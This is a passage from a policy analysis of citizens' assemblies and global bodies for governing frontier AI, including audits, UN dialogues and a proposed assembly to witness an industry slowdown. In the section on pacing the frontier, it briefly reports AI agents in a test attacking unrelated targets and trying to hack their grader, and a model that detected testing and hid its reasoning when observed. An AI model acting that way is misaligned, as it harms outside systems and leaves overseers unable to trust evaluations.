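| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord therefore has a timetable, which the public consultations lacked, but it gives the public no part in any of the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government, so each company can hire its own. The Accord also sets no standards for an auditor's independence and does not require companies to publish the audits, so outsiders may have to take a company's word that it has passed.

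The simplest improvement would be for the company to publish the auditor's main findings with its own reply, after removing details that would help an attacker. A future citizen panel could then start from an audit instead of a company's briefing.

Austin's main complaint is that executives and officials are settling these matters in private. The Accord calls for regular company meetings to develop standards, which looks to her like an informal waiver of antitrust law, the law against rivals colluding. The administration could tolerate coordination it likes and still threaten to prosecute coordination that slows development. If a citizen panel asked several developers to delay their models, a hostile official could likewise treat their joint compliance as a cartel.

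At least one signatory already considers voluntary promises inadequate. In a blog post of 1 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a legal requirement could ensure that every company complies, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, tests and audits, to give independent evaluators full access to the companies, and to limit the speed of development. Those measures would mostly give power to specialists, but a legislature willing to pass them could use the same law to require developers to put certain decisions to a citizen panel and explain publicly any refusal to follow its advice.

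## A permanent global citizens' assembly on AI

A law passed in Washington or Brussels applies to the developers that operate there, but what they build affects people everywhere. Several groups therefore want a citizens' assembly with members from around the world. A permanent body of this kind, the Global Citizens' Assembly, has existed since 2024. Its first subjects were climate and food, and its organisers want it to take up AI.

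### From a magazine article to a permanent assembly

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his scepticism about AI, urged the US Congress to create an agency to regulate the technology. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, objected that neither man had mentioned the public, and proposed a global assembly that would run alongside local ones. The global assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write policies to suit their own political and legal systems.

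Landemore and colleagues proposed that the UN commission the process, since it was the most likely source of legitimacy at the global level. Separate groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI, would design and run it. This is an odd role for AI leaders in a plan to give the public a say, because whoever designs an assembly influences which questions it considers and which experts it hears from. Landemore and colleagues also wanted the governing body to include former members of citizens' assemblies, balanced between the global North and South. These former members could restrain the industry's representatives if they had enough votes.

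Shortly before the 2024 World Economic Forum, Landemore returned to the idea with Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which was preparing to set up a permanent global assembly. Their joint article for Democracy Without Borders, *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, names AI as a subject for the new body. It also mentions a more radical proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replace the board's appointed members with one. That assembly would have had real power over a single developer, unlike an assembly under the UN, which would address all developers without controlling any of them.

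Iswe and the University of Oxford held a conference on the permanent assembly in July 2024, with a workshop on AI. The assembly's founders launched it in New York that September, at the same time as the UN's Summit of the Future. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and other countries backed it. Support from a few governments gives the assembly a hearing, but it is much less than the UN mandate envisioned in the 2023 article.

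### What the assembly has done so far

The assembly grew out of a pilot that met online alongside COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference. Under its present model, community assemblies in many places feed their conclusions into a central "civic assembly" of people drawn by lot. For its first full exercise, on climate and food, it worked with the Brazilian government, which hosted COP30 in November 2025. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the organisers drew 100 people, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and made policy recommendations.

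Davies works for Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. He thinks the exercise shows how citizens from many countries can contribute to a global decision. The timing makes this less convincing. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that the civic assembly had only just finished its transnational sessions in late March 2026, about four months after COP30 ended. Some of its work may have reached the negotiators earlier, but its final recommendations probably came too late for the conference it was linked to.

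A hundred seats is also very few for the whole world. If organisers drew members in proportion to population, each seat would represent about 82 million people. India would have about 18 members, China 17 and the United States four. Vanuatu, which backed the assembly from the start, would have roughly a 1 in 250 chance of a single seat. Organisers can give small countries extra seats, but then a person's chance of selection depends on nationality. They would also find it hard to recruit in countries that punish dissent, and harder still to protect members who disagreed with their government and then went home.

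The assembly was supposed to take up AI next. Patel, who directed it, and Wilson wrote in March 2025 that deliberations would begin in early 2026. But in May 2026 Davies was still writing that the model "could" address AI, which suggests that the plan had slipped. The assembly now supports a wider campaign, the Citizens' Track, which is asking the UN to make room for a global citizens' assembly on AI.

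### Five designs for global deliberation on AI

Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito published an options paper in September 2024 after a series of meetings with specialists in AI and public participation. It considers five designs. Organisers have already tried something close to most of them, so there is some evidence of their strengths and weaknesses.

In a *deliberative review*, a panel of citizens follows an AI summit or studies a scientific report and publishes its response. Connected by Data convened one such panel, the People's Panel on AI, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Over four days, members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance watched broadcasts from the summit, went to fringe events and questioned experts who had taken part. They then wrote recommendations for governments and people attending summits.

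Such a panel is cheap and has a natural timetable, but a summit may be a poor place to seek influence. AI summits often resemble trade shows, and even the researchers and campaigners who get inside have little effect on the agenda, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). More than 90 countries signed the declaration of the 2026 New Delhi summit, which includes no way to track whether they keep their voluntary commitments. A standing review panel could do this by asking at each summit whether countries had kept the promises they made at the last one.

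An *independent global assembly* would draw its members by lot from the world's population, as the Global Citizens' Assembly does, and address its conclusions to governments, companies and the UN together. Because no government or company convenes it, none can stop it from discussing an awkward question, but none has promised to respond to its conclusions either. It also costs much more than a review panel because organisers must recruit, interpret for and support people across many languages and time zones.

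*Distributed dialogues* are many local discussions of the same questions. A central organiser supplies the materials, local groups decide who takes part, and someone combines the results. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned one on AI in schools. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms, and within six weeks more than 1,000 students had given their views. The students stressed that AI should not damage their relationships with teachers. Davies says the exercise led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools, though Connected by Data worked on the project and so has an interest in its success.

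Schools are unusually easy places to hold these discussions because the students are already there. Elsewhere, a library or campaign group that offers to host one will mostly attract its own users or supporters, and even a thousand such meetings won't produce a representative sample. A worldwide dialogue on frontier AI would also have no equivalent of the department that asked for the British exercise's answers and could act on them.

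*Online collective intelligence* replaces meetings with software. On Pol.is, a platform used in Taiwan, people vote on one another's statements, and machine learning identifies statements that show common ground between groups that otherwise disagree. Landemore and colleagues report that half of Taiwan's 23.5 million people have participated digitally, on subjects such as the regulation of Uber. Few can have spent days weighing evidence, as assembly members do. Participants are usually self-selected, and people without internet access cannot take part, although AI may already affect their schooling, jobs or health care. Davies therefore wants community organisations to recruit people whom online consultations miss.

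Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, gives a practical reason to follow this advice. In Denver, the housing authority told residents about digital programmes through places they already trusted. The same programmes went unnoticed in Atlanta, where nobody did this. A letter inviting someone to join a global assembly would probably also go unnoticed in many places unless a local teacher or health worker could vouch for it.

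The last design is a *commissioning body*, which would arrange for others to hold deliberations when an institution needed them. It is closest to the design in the 2023 article, in which the UN commissions the process and other groups run it. A commissioning body could choose a quick online exercise for one question and a full assembly for another, and its staff could learn from both. But it would also choose which questions to address. It could leave that choice to former assembly members, as Eastern Belgium originally did.

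The options paper recommended four next steps: finding institutions willing to receive citizens' conclusions, investing in deliberation at scale, building infrastructure for learning, and making links with social movements. Patel and Wilson say the permanent assembly has adopted all four, though they concede that much remains to be done. Finding willing institutions matters most, and became the main demand of the Citizens' Track.

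### The Citizens' Track

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all 193 member states have a seat. Soon afterwards, Davies and Colom (2025) argued in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* that citizens could make the Dialogue different from the many other AI conferences. The campaign that followed takes its name from the diplomatic term "track", meaning a channel for talks.

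The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 2,000 people from different regions and sectors took part, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026). On the second day the campaign launched its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Davies wrote it with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson, and the Iswe Foundation published it.

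The white paper asks the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", fixed places in an official process where they hear and consider citizens' conclusions. It asks funders to pay for both community assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to global talks. It also asks practitioners to produce reliable materials that any local group can use.

Davies's submission to the UN in May is more specific. He suggested that:

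- the scientific panel's report should address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes to AI;
- the Dialogue should identify questions that need wider public discussion, and invite assemblies around the world to report on them in 2027;
- a transnational civic assembly should contribute to the agenda before each Dialogue and have a slot in the main programme;
- affected communities should help to check whether governments and companies keep their commitments;
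- a standing mechanism should track how citizens' contributions shaped the discussions, and tell the participants.

These requests are modest. The last would let people learn what became of their advice, but it would not require governments to give reasons for rejecting it, as Eastern Belgium's parliament must. The Dialogue cannot bind its members, so a formal duty to respond would produce little more than explanations. A slot in the main programme costs the UN almost nothing, which makes it a realistic first demand. Early input to the agenda would be worth more, because diplomats have usually settled what they will discuss by the time the main sessions begin.

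The campaign supports its case with a collection of more than 80 public participation projects on AI from the past five years. They involved over 200,000 people, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. The collection shows that people in many countries will discuss AI when invited, and that organisers have many methods to choose from. It is weaker evidence that participation works. Practitioners submitted their own cases and were asked on the form what each contributed to good practice, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026). Projects that were ignored are therefore unlikely to have been submitted.

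### Who would host it, and what the UN has answered

Connected by Data is the interim secretariat, and another organisation may take over. Three weeks after the launch, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) described plans for a delivery unit that would work like a start-up. Davies was still looking for an established organisation to handle the unit's money. The next steps had no dedicated budget. He had relied on an AI coding agent to build the campaign's website and online collection of cases with the time and money available. The University of Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence had provided seed funding for the collection.

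The campaign nevertheless hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the next Dialogue, in 2027. According to its website, Citizens' Track on AI, it held workshops in September online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for these assemblies. The campaign distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. Holding hundreds looks attainable for the shorter formats, which volunteers can run with good instructions. A formal assembly needs professional recruitment and facilitation, and a global one also needs interpreters.

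The UN's response has been friendly but vague. It accepted the launch as an official side event of the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and human rights groups, wrote in its report of a related event that Ambassador Lopez of El Salvador, who co-chaired the first Dialogue, spoke of deliberately bringing missing voices into the next one. She also said that the Dialogue builds on national and regional processes and does not replace them. Her remarks fit a plan based on community assemblies, but they don't commit the UN to any of the docking points. On 31 July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which will have new co-chairs.

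When Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue, he said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, because a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent. His remark gave the campaign a better argument than any promise of a slot. The same concentration is why the Dialogue can do so little about the problem. A citizens' assembly attached to the Dialogue could inform diplomats from all 193 states, but most of those states have no frontier developer to regulate.

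### One Project's Global AI Assembly

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* makes a far more ambitious proposal, a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) with the power to set binding limits. One Project is an organisation co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana.

GAIA's two main parts would be citizens' assemblies and a body of technical experts accountable to them. The assemblies would decide what purposes AI should serve, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth AI creates. The experts would turn these decisions into enforceable standards. For instance, if the citizens decided that no company may release a model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the experts would have to define "substantial" and specify the tests. GAIA would also hold shares in large AI companies for the public. Cities and states would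 have their own assemblies for matters such as data centres and the use of AI in public services.

The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. One Project likes its combination of technical expertise and independence from any single government. But the IAEA's authority comes from states. Governments founded it by treaty, and their representatives, not citizens drawn by lot, sit on its board. Inspectors enter a country under an agreement with its government, and the agency refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. An AI agency set up the same way could contain citizens' assemblies only if the founding governments chose to include them and agreed beforehand to accept their decisions.

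One Project accepts that existing governments and institutions would do most of the enforcing. The tools it lists include control over advanced chips, laws such as the EU's AI Act, taxes, lawsuits, local agreements and public shareholdings. All except the shareholdings depend on someone else using an existing power. If the American government disliked a limit the assemblies set, it could decline to restrict any chips, and the limit would then be only a recommendation. The White House has failed to agree on a federally supervised standards body for AI, so it seems unlikely to give a stronger power to foreigners chosen by lottery.

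Public ownership is the most original part of the plan, because a shareholder's vote works without a treaty. With enough shares, GAIA could appoint directors who could stop a release. One Project thinks public ownership is most likely to come about in a crisis, with governments demanding shares in return for a bailout. That is plausible for a company in trouble, but the company that most needs watching may be doing too well to need a bailout.

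One Project also argues that GAIA could work without China, because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips. It compares GAIA to the IAEA, which did not need the Soviet Union's agreement on every point. The comparison is awkward, since the Soviet Union helped to found the agency. The reliance on chips is also doubtful. Despite limits on chip exports to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that alarmed its American competitors, although Patel and Wilson note that some American technology leaders questioned the company's claims. An assembly without Chinese citizens would also exclude about a sixth of humanity, which would undermine its claim to be global.

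As evidence of public support, One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans favoured citizen panels helping to set the rules for AI, with support across party lines. This poll is more relevant than those on whether AI is moving too fast, because it concerns citizen panels. But helping to set rules is a much weaker role than setting binding ones, and respondents may have pictured a panel of Americans rather than a global one. One Project also wrongly describes the proposals of the French climate convention, one of its precedents, as binding.

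### The case for local assemblies

Some of the sharpest criticism of global assemblies comes from people who design citizens' assemblies professionally. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no global public authority "with teeth" exists to carry out a global assembly's advice. They add that global exercises tend to produce recommendations too broad to use. Their example is the pilot assembly on climate, whose declaration consists of seven high-level, one-sentence statements, including a call for governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz found hardly any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

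They prefer assemblies close to where people use AI. A hospital's patients or a university's students know the setting, can see whether anyone acts on their advice, and may hold different values from people in another country. A local assembly can also settle a specific question, such as how students and teachers may use generative AI, because the institution that asked can change its rules. Verhulst's research centre, the GovLab, has collected 153 examples of local AI governance.

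Vague recommendations are the weaker part of the objection, because organisers can address them, as they did in Eastern Belgium. A global assembly with 40 hours of learning and a narrow question could probably do better than seven sentences. But better drafting won't create an authority that has to act on the recommendations, and Verhulst and Chwalisz are right about that.

Patel and Wilson reply that power over AI lies at the global level, and that national regulation mostly deals with harms after they have happened. *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026), a guide to transnational assemblies, observes that most assemblies work within borders that problems such as digital governance cross. The risks of frontier AI clearly cross them too. Someone in one country can use a model trained in another to attack a hospital's computers in a third, where a citizens' assembly can do little about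 it.

The companies that train frontier models have headquarters, staff and data centres in particular countries, whose legislatures could regulate them now. An assembly that reported to the US Congress would therefore be closer to the decisions than one that reported to the UN. But it would leave out almost everyone outside the United States, and Americans might accept risks to people abroad in return for benefits at home. The best argument for a global assembly is that it could speak for people whom no national assembly represents, even without binding powers. This would be particularly useful on questions that several governments must settle together, such as whether to slow the race to build more capable systems.

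In practice the two camps disagree mainly about money. Verhulst and Chwalisz want both local and global layers, but they would rather share funds among local and regional assemblies than invest heavily in a single global one. From the start, Landemore and colleagues gave local assemblies the job of writing policy, and GAIA leaves local decisions to local people. The Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded, now supports the Citizens' Track. With no dedicated budget, the campaign has begun with a toolkit for community assemblies, the part of the plan that needs the least money and no permission from the UN.

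## A citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI

No authority is obliged to act on the conclusions of a global citizens' assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), two advocates of such an assembly, Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that developers and governments would slow down if each could trust its rivals to do the same, and that a citizens' assembly could help create that trust. The assembly might be able to do this even if no authority had to act on its conclusions.

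### The call to pace the frontier

Landemore and Tang were responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who on 12 September had urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

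He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, not halting training. His plan has three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

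Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That kind of slowdown would be hard to trust, since a company could release nothing for a year and still be developing new capabilities in private as fast as it could.

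Amodei mentions public deliberation as something slower progress would leave time for. Landemore and Tang instead treat it as a way to bring about the slowdown.

### Two races, one inside the other

AI companies compete with one another, and the American and Chinese governments compete for the lead. Any company or country that slows down alone risks giving its rivals an advantage. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI said in 2025 it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

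Landemore and Tang call this a double collective-action problem, because the race between countries helps keep the race between companies going. American companies and officials argue against binding regulation mainly by warning that China would win. If the American and Chinese governments could agree to slow down, that argument would lose its force in the United States.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people describe them as the latter, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag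 stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that a company or country could win by racing.

The difference matters because players in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheating, which between countries would mean something like a world regulator. In a stag hunt, players need only good reason to believe that the others will hold back.

### How much trust a slowdown needs

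A simple calculation shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice. Suppose, for illustration only, that joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, which is at least 6 only when *p* is at least 0.6. A government that put this probability at 0.59 would race, even though both sides would prefer joint restraint.

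More parties make this harder. If four others must all hold back, a party needs *p*⁴ to be at least 0.6, so each of the four must be about 88% reliable. If each were only 60% reliable, all four would hold back just 13% of the time. These figures assume that the four decide independently. In practice, one company's breach would probably tempt the others, and if the group tends to stay or leave together, each member can be less than 88% reliable.

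Changing the payoffs changes the answer a great deal.

| Illustrative case, two parties | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic stag hunt | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| Early warning of a breach | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Larger reward for racing alone | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 | No amount is enough |

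Early warning helps because a party that learns of a breach quickly can start racing again before it has lost much. Inspection can therefore make a slowdown possible even between rivals who expect each other to cheat fairly often. But inspection cannot make an agreement hold if a party would gain more from racing alone than from joint restraint.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Landemore and Tang say assurance has two parts, verification and a witness whom every side believes. They think the embedded evaluators could supply the verification. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models'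 risks, but Amodei admits that the company still chooses what to leave out, as Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

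METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

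This is much more than participants in the companies' public consultations received, but it falls short of the original promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, calls the pledge excellent. He adds that the companies have not given fully employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. Secrecy about architecture may be commercially reasonable, but it could also hide the kind of advance a rival would most like to know about.

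Evaluators with full access would still face technical limits. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. To verify a slowdown, though, evaluators only have to establish whether the company is training what it said it would, at the speed it promised, rather than prove that a model is safe. They can get some of the evidence from computer logs and conversations with staff.

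Even speed is hard to define. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. Amodei takes the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but those agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. An agreement on pace would therefore depend on inspectors inside data centres in both China and the United States.

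### Why the evaluators are not enough

Landemore and Tang object to relying on evaluators on the grounds that the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. They argue that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's view that evaluators need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company they assess. But a company that chooses its evaluator can replace it the next year. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR may well resist such pressure, but a suspicious competitor cannot be sure that it will. A Chinese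 official has even less reason to rely on six Americans invited in by an American company.

The objection about thresholds is even stronger. If a company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, that limit may be far too lenient, even if an honest evaluator confirms that the company stayed within it.

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its advantage as a witness is that no rival picks its members. The members also have no career in the industry to protect, and most will never need a favour from a developer.

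Assembly members could not inspect a data centre themselves, however. They would hear evidence from evaluators, so their verdict could be no better than the evaluators' access. An assembly is more useful where the facts are known and people disagree about what they mean. If METR complained that Anthropic had removed an important passage, for example, the members could read it in confidence and say who was right. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two roles of this kind. An assembly could agree in advance on the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. The second role is close to that of a witness and does not require members to make decisions on the timetable of a product launch.

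A panel of scientists from many countries could also act as a witness, and would understand the evidence faster than a citizens' assembly. But its members would be easier to accuse of bias, because governments or scientific bodies would have appointed them and many would have worked with AI companies. Nobody has yet tested which of the two a rival would believe.

### Landemore's plan in three tiers

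A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore described how a global assembly could come about. If there were a few years to do it, she would hold the local and global assemblies that she, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed in 2023. Because there may not be that much time, she suggests starting with something faster.

The first tier is a worldwide consultation through the companies' chatbots. In a week, the companies could ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. Breaking down the results by region could show where people disagree. Landemore expects, for instance, more concern about individual privacy in the West and more about development in Africa and India.

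In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the reasons the models had given for it. The third tier would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran out, the first draft would still be available.

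Landemore acknowledges that the first tier's users are unrepresentative and its models' values are narrow, and she worries that outsiders would find it hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. She suggests that several models could debate the draft and record the positions they abandoned, but she concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. The slower tiers are supposed to correct these faults.

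That makes the plan a reasonable way to find out what people want from AI, but a poor way to produce the witness that she and Tang describe. The first tier would use the companies' customers, platforms and models, so it would be no more independent of them than the evaluators are. That tier would also miss most Chinese people unless Chinese companies ran a parallel consultation, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The third tier could be independent, but Landemore expects the slower deliberation to take several years, and Amodei's warning was about the next six to 12 months. The assembly might still be ready in time for a later stage of the race, or for an agreement that the governments had already reached and wanted someone to oversee.

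### Whether Washington and Beijing would believe it

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). China's foreign ministry complained about fearmongering, partly in response to Amodei's demand that the United States keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

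These reactions suggest that Beijing would look closely at who had designed and paid for an assembly. It would probably reject one that American foundations had funded, or that a Taiwanese ambassador had helped to create, whatever the members decided. But the reactions were to a proposal by the head of an American company, so they don't show how Beijing would treat an assembly with Chinese members.

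Landemore's August plan addresses governments that refuse to take part. The constitution would not be binding, but, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it could gain influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. Countries that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. That might persuade a middle-sized country, but it is less likely to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, or China, which already faces American limits on buying them.

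A government might also accept a witness it disliked if its own citizens trusted the witness. Patel and Wilson made a similar argument in 2025, hoping that a global assembly would educate millions of people and so counterbalance the nationalist race. *AI and Democratic Publics* gives a reason for doubt. It criticises the emphasis that Landemore and others place on lotteries and deliberation, and argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly that meets for a limited time has no party or movement to repeat its verdict when a president calls it a hoax. Landemore's local assemblies and referendums might build a wider following, but only in countries that allowed them.

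### Drawing members in closed societies

A representative assembly of 100 would need about 17 members from China. Organisers would need names and addresses to select them by lot, and the government controls the population registers. It could decide who received an invitation, coach the people who accepted and question them when they came home. A secret ballot would protect their votes, but not what they said in a small group with other members from China.

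Each way around this problem would discredit the assembly in either Washington or Beijing. If Beijing helped with the draw, Washington would suspect it of screening the members. If organisers recruited Chinese people living abroad, Beijing would reject them as unrepresentative, with some reason. Landemore wants assemblies in every country and region, but she does not explain how to hold them where the government punishes dissent.

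A narrow question might reduce the pressure. Amodei's ladder of possible agreements with China runs from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. Chinese members could probably speak more freely about the weapons ban than about a pause, because their government has little reason to oppose the ban. But an assembly limited to subjects on which the two governments already agree would have less to add.

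### Whether the race is a stag hunt

The New Indian Express tests this part of the argument against a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a race between two players, which can lead to four situations depending on the gap in their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In Safe Harmony both players pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, a stag hunt, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In Subversion the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

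On this reading, Amodei's plan assumes Subversion. He expects China to keep going and wants export controls to stop it from taking advantage. He also limits any slowdown to what America's lead over China allows. The preprint finds that Subversion ends when the player behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. An assembly might help bring about that change by making the danger more widely understood, but this is a different job from reassuring two sides that already want to stop.

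In September, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If he means it, the reward for racing alone is far above the 9 in the table, and the game may be a prisoner's dilemma. But politicians exaggerate, and a president who expects to negotiate has reason to sound unwilling.

China also has a problem with the terms on offer, because a slowdown that preserved America's lead would leave it permanently second. Suppose that joint restraint on those terms was worth only 5 to Beijing, while racing was still worth 6. Beijing would then race even if it were certain that the Americans would hold back. A witness could not change this, because Beijing would need a better offer rather than more trust. Landemore and Tang's argument is therefore more convincing for the companies, whose leaders have at least said that they would prefer to slow down together. But the companies can also be coerced, since Congress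 could pass a law that bound all the American ones.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the payoffs by examining how an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already proved, so a slowdown would leave them less to follow. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and holding finished models back for longer would probably leave the true gap about the same.

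These estimates are uncertain, and the theft of model weights or research secrets could make them wrong. If they are roughly right, the United States would lose much less by slowing down alone than the fear of China implies. In the basic stag hunt, the payoff for holding back alone might rise from 0 to 5, which would lower the trust required from 60% to 20%. If that payoff rose above 6, the United States would do better to slow down whatever China did.

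Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he now wants Congress to legislate on the pace of development without waiting for China. He welcomes the incident hotline that the White House has agreed with Beijing, a modest assurance that the two governments arranged directly. If the United States can afford to move first, citizens who want a slower pace have less need for a witness Beijing believes and more need for a way to influence Congress.

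## Proposals for national bodies in Britain and the United States

A national assembly, unlike a global one, has a government that can carry out its conclusions. Two proposals published in May and June 2026 would take advantage of this. The University of Edinburgh proposes a permanent citizens' assembly to advise the British government. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a council of American citizens to choose the values of the AI models that the federal government buys. An older draft constitution, for a body called AIRA, would let citizens write rules for AI companies in any country, but only for companies that had agreed to obey them.

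### The Edinburgh assembly

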